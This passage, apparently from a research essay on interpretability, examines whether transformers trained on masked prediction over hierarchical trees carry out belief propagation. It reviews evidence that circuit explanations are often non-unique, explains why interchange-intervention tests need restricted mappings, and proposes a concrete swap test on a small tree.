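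Attention maps can be just as ambiguous. *Transformers Are Uninterpretable with Myopic Methods* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves that a transformer can process languages of nested brackets correctly even when a layer's attention pattern is almost random. A closing bracket therefore need not attend to its partner, even though the textbook solution matches them by keeping a stack of open brackets. In the paper's experiments, ordinary training also reached very different solutions. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) similarly found that shallow networks learned to simulate automata without following the states one by one, and that these shortcuts tended to be brittle on unfamiliar inputs.

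Trees allow at least as many alternatives. A network could get the same probabilities by running the two-pass algorithm, building up the table, or looking up blocks of leaves in a stored list.

### How many explanations fit one network?

Even a single network can have many explanations that pass the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively for explanations.

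They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is deleted, and found 85. They then tried to label the units in each circuit as logic gates in ways consistent with how the units responded, and found an average of 536 labellings per circuit. In a second search, they started from two particular algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of units that could stand for the algorithms' intermediate variables. They counted a match only if changing the units always had the effect expected from the algorithm. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

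The second search matters more here because it used the test behind the fourth claim and still did not single out an algorithm. The counts exaggerate the problem somewhat, since two placements of the same algorithm count as different explanations. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from a little added noise, so an explanation can easily fit by luck. By contrast, a 16-leaf tree with one masked leaf has about 17 billion inputs, and a message is a list of probabilities rather than a single bit.

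But larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks that computed several logic gates at once with the same weights had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. That is mildly encouraging for masked prediction on trees, where one set of weights has to fill in any of 16 leaves.

Redundancy is one source of the ambiguity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two units, A and B, both copy an input bit X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Deleting A leaves a working circuit, and so does deleting B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two circuits are the same size, but editing single units does. If X is 0 and someone sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, whereas a circuit containing only B would still output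 0. Only the explanation that includes both units passes every such test.

The fixed-tree construction is redundant in this way, because up to eight leaves of a 16-leaf tree hold copies of the same message. Deleting one of eight copies has almost no effect, so a researcher running a deletion test could wrongly conclude that the message is irrelevant.

### Many circuits or many mechanisms?

One reply is that different circuits may describe the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, such as giving D after "A B C D … A B C". Circuits found with rare tokens had different connections from circuits found with common ones, but connections that appeared only in the rare-token circuits also helped on common tokens,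 and vice versa. A core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance in all but the smallest model.

The search procedure removes connections one at a time, so when two connections can substitute for each other, small differences in the data determine which one remains. Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by deleting components that six of the networks used different components for the two rules. They found that the tests distinguished the two rules.

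This doesn't settle the matter for other tasks. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices an analyst has to make and got circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in existing language models and found that alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and rarer when it was confident. If the same holds for networks trained on trees, the circuits would be most ambiguous when messages are uncertain, which is also when the task requires real probabilistic inference.

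*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect many circuits in large networks. It proves that, under its assumptions, several circuits with little overlap can each reproduce the same behaviour. The number of possible subsets of connections grows so quickly with network size that some very different subsets must add up to nearly the same output. The theorem concerns which parts suffice when the rest are removed, so it doesn't imply that the intact network runs several algorithms.

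A second, pragmatic reply comes from Méloux and colleagues, who suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know whether a network's probabilities are reliable, but less satisfying for someone asking whether training discovers belief propagation, because that question is about the algorithm itself.

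### How much freedom to allow in the mapping

The standard test for the fourth claim is an interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies part of an internal vector from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. The researcher then copies the corresponding variable between two runs of the algorithm and compares the results. This requires a mapping from parts of the vector to the algorithm's variables.

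If any mapping is allowed, the test can't show which algorithm a network runs. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. The main assumption is that no layer loses information about the input. A sufficiently complicated mapping can recover the whole input from the vector, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and choose a new vector that makes the network give that answer. The network can therefore pass the test without running the algorithm, because the mapping runs it instead.

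The problem also occurs in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested language models on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. With a flexible mapping, models with random weights passed the interchange test 100% of the time. Passing the test with such a mapping therefore doesn't show that a model has learned anything.

Linear mappings, which can only rotate or reflect the vectors, behaved better. Their success rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, though it sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, which suggests that a linear mapping can itself contribute a little to the result. Testing on new material was also a useful check, because the flexible mapping's success collapsed when the test sentences contained names absent from its training data.

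Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, defend the approach and build the restriction into their definition. On their account, a system carries out an algorithm if both respond the same way to interventions under some mapping from a suitable class. They describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. No group of individual units corresponded to the algorithm's variables, but rotating the vectors revealed them. They leave the choice of class partly open and tie it to what makes an explanation good, particularly whether it predicts behaviour and generalises.

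If a network matches an algorithm on almost every input, then strictly it carries out a slightly different algorithm that includes the mistakes. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler, ideal algorithm may still be the better explanation, with the mistakes counted as misrepresentations. This seems sensible for a tree network with errors in the third decimal place, but it would be a poor choice for Mess3, because the approximate update predicts features of the attention layer that exact filtering doesn't. Which description is better depends on whether some other algorithm explains a pattern in the network's errors.

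### Errors on unfamiliar inputs

The strongest behavioural argument for belief propagation is also based on errors. Networks trained on truncated trees were wrong on the full tree in the same way as BP_k, which Garnier-Brun and colleagues treat as their first piece of evidence that the networks approximate BP_k.

The argument counts against crude heuristics, but it can't be used to distinguish between exact algorithms for the same tree, because two-pass belief propagation and the single-pass table would produce identical mistakes.

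Researchers could learn more about a network's method from where it departs from the exact answer for its own training tree, because different methods may fail on different inputs. Leaked attention would do the most harm on improbable sequences, while a stored list of common blocks would do worst on rare blocks. Researchers could test whether either pattern predicts the masked-prediction networks' errors on uniformly random sequences.

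### Does training find these solutions?

Two results from 2026 prove that training can find a hierarchical or step-by-step solution, though neither covers a transformer trained on masked prediction.

*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) studies trees in which each symbol has m equally likely rules and each group of children has only one possible parent. It proves that a convolutional network with ℓ layers can learn to predict the root from all the leaves using roughly m^ℓ examples, leaving out smaller factors. An earlier conjecture is that shallow networks need about mⁿ examples, where n is the number of leaves. With four rules per symbol, four layers and 16 leaves, these come to 256 and 4.3 billion, although the omitted factors could be large for such a small tree.

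The architecture makes the task much easier because it already groups the leaves into the right blocks and applies the same weights to every block within a layer. Training is also unusual in that it proceeds one layer at a time, starting from the leaves, with each layer trained to predict the root from the first block alone. The nonlinear part of each layer is random and fixed, so finding the remaining weights is an ordinary regression problem with a single best solution.

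What the layers learn to store matters most for the five claims. In a hand-made construction, each layer would output the parent's symbol. Ren and colleagues explain that training can't be expected to recover that code, because the examples never show the hidden symbols. Each layer instead learns the probabilities of the root's symbol given one block. In the four-leaf tree from the first section, the left-hand pairs (1, 1) and (2, 2) both come from a parent with symbol 1 and give the root probabilities 0.571 and 0.429. The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 1) come from symbol 2 and give 0.333 and 0.667. These numbers can stand in for the parent's symbol, since pairs with the same parent symbol get the same numbers. A probe trained to read the parent's symbol would therefore succeed, even though the network uses a different code from the construction.

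The theorem's setting also leaves out the hard part of exact inference, which is combining uncertain messages, because all the leaves are visible and every block has one possible parent.

The second result does concern transformers. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search, which explores a graph by following edges and backtracking at dead ends. The transformer outputs one move at a time and takes its earlier moves as input, so it can run for as many sequential steps as the search requires, unlike belief propagation in a single pass.

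Much of their solution is also in place before training starts. The first layer is fixed, as are the parts of the second layer that determine what each head writes. Training adjusts only how the second layer's two heads match queries with keys. The training examples are all the possible relabelings of one small graph, and this symmetry reduces the analysis to eight numbers. From suitable starting values, the error shrinks towards zero on every directed graph with the same number of nodes. In a test on 300 random graphs with 16 nodes, it shrank at the predicted rates.

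The starting values matter. If all the trainable entries start equal, and the slope of the ReLU at zero is taken to be zero, the head for backtracking never becomes active. Weights that carry out a correct search still exist, but training doesn't reach them.

Together the theorems make it more plausible that gradient descent can build a solution level by level when the lower levels already help with the task. They do not show whether a standard encoder whose weights are all trained at once would learn the single-pass table, the two-pass algorithm or something else.

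### A swap test on the tree

An interchange intervention would be a good way to find out. In the four-leaf tree, suppose leaf 1 is masked and leaves 2, 3 and 4 have symbols 2, 1 and 2. Leaves 3 and 4 show that their parent Y has symbol 2, and leaf 1 has symbol 1 with probability 0.5. In a second sequence, leaf 4 has symbol 1 instead. Y then has symbol 1, and leaf 1 has symbol 1 with probability 0.6.

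The test runs a two-layer network on both sequences and stops after layer 1. It then copies Y's message from the second run into the first, at the positions of leaves 3 and 4, and runs layer 2. If the network follows the single-pass construction, the answer should change from 0.5 to 0.6.

One can also copy the message at only one of the two positions. In the construction, leaf 1 then receives the average of the old and new messages, as if Y were equally likely to have either symbol. The upward rule gives weights of 0.18 and 0.14 for the two values of leaf 1, so the first value has probability 0.5625. Averaging the two original answers would instead give 0.55.

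The next table compares the construction with two other networks that give the same probabilities on every ordinary input. In one, leaf 1 reads Y's message only from leaf 4. In the other, leaf 1 collects all the visible symbols in layer 1 and looks up the answer in layer 2.

| Message copied at | Single-pass construction | Reads only leaf 4 | Looks up all the leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither position | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
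| Leaf 3 only | 0.5625 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Leaf 4 only | 0.5625 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| Both positions | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.500 |

The first two networks both use messages and differ only in how they fetch them. The third doesn't use Y's message. The test should compare probabilities, because a score that counted only the most probable symbol would treat the table's 0.5625 and 0.600 as the same answer.

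On a 16-leaf tree, the test could use the ancestor two levels above leaves 5 to 8. After layer 2, all four leaf positions should hold this ancestor's message, and in layer 3 a masked leaf 1 should attend to them. The researcher would copy the message at one, two, three and then all four positions and compare each result with the prediction.

In a trained network, nobody knows in advance which directions in the vectors hold the message. Copying whole vectors would avoid this problem, but the vectors might also contain the four leaves' own symbols, which a later layer could use instead of the message. The researcher would therefore need to fit a linear mapping and test it on leaf patterns left out of the fitting. Four leaves with four possible symbols can form 256 patterns, and in the grammar of Garnier-Brun and colleagues exactly 64 of them lead to each ancestor symbol. A mapping fitted on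 half the patterns should work on the other half if it captures the message. If it captures a mixture of leaf symbols, it will probably fail, much as the mapping for sentences failed on new names. Fitting a mapping to an untrained network in the same way would show how much of the success came from the mapping itself.

The message should also have the right effect whichever leaf is masked. If leaf 12 is masked instead of leaf 1, the same edit at leaves 5 to 8 should change the answer by the amount that belief propagation gives for leaf 12. An accidental mapping would be unlikely to match belief propagation in both cases.

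With a single masked leaf, the copied message is always certain, so the test only replaces one known symbol with another. Testing uncertain messages would require a network trained on several masked leaves or on noisy ones, because a network might not use its normal algorithm on unfamiliar kinds of input.

Success would support the fourth claim for the messages tested. Testing the fifth would require examining the layers. In the single-pass construction, attention depends only on position, so replacing each head's attention weights with their average over many sequences should leave the outputs almost unchanged. The feed-forward network should turn any two sibling messages into their parent's message. If there are four symbols and each message puts all its probability on one of them, there are only 16 pairs to try, and the results should agree with the transition tensor M.
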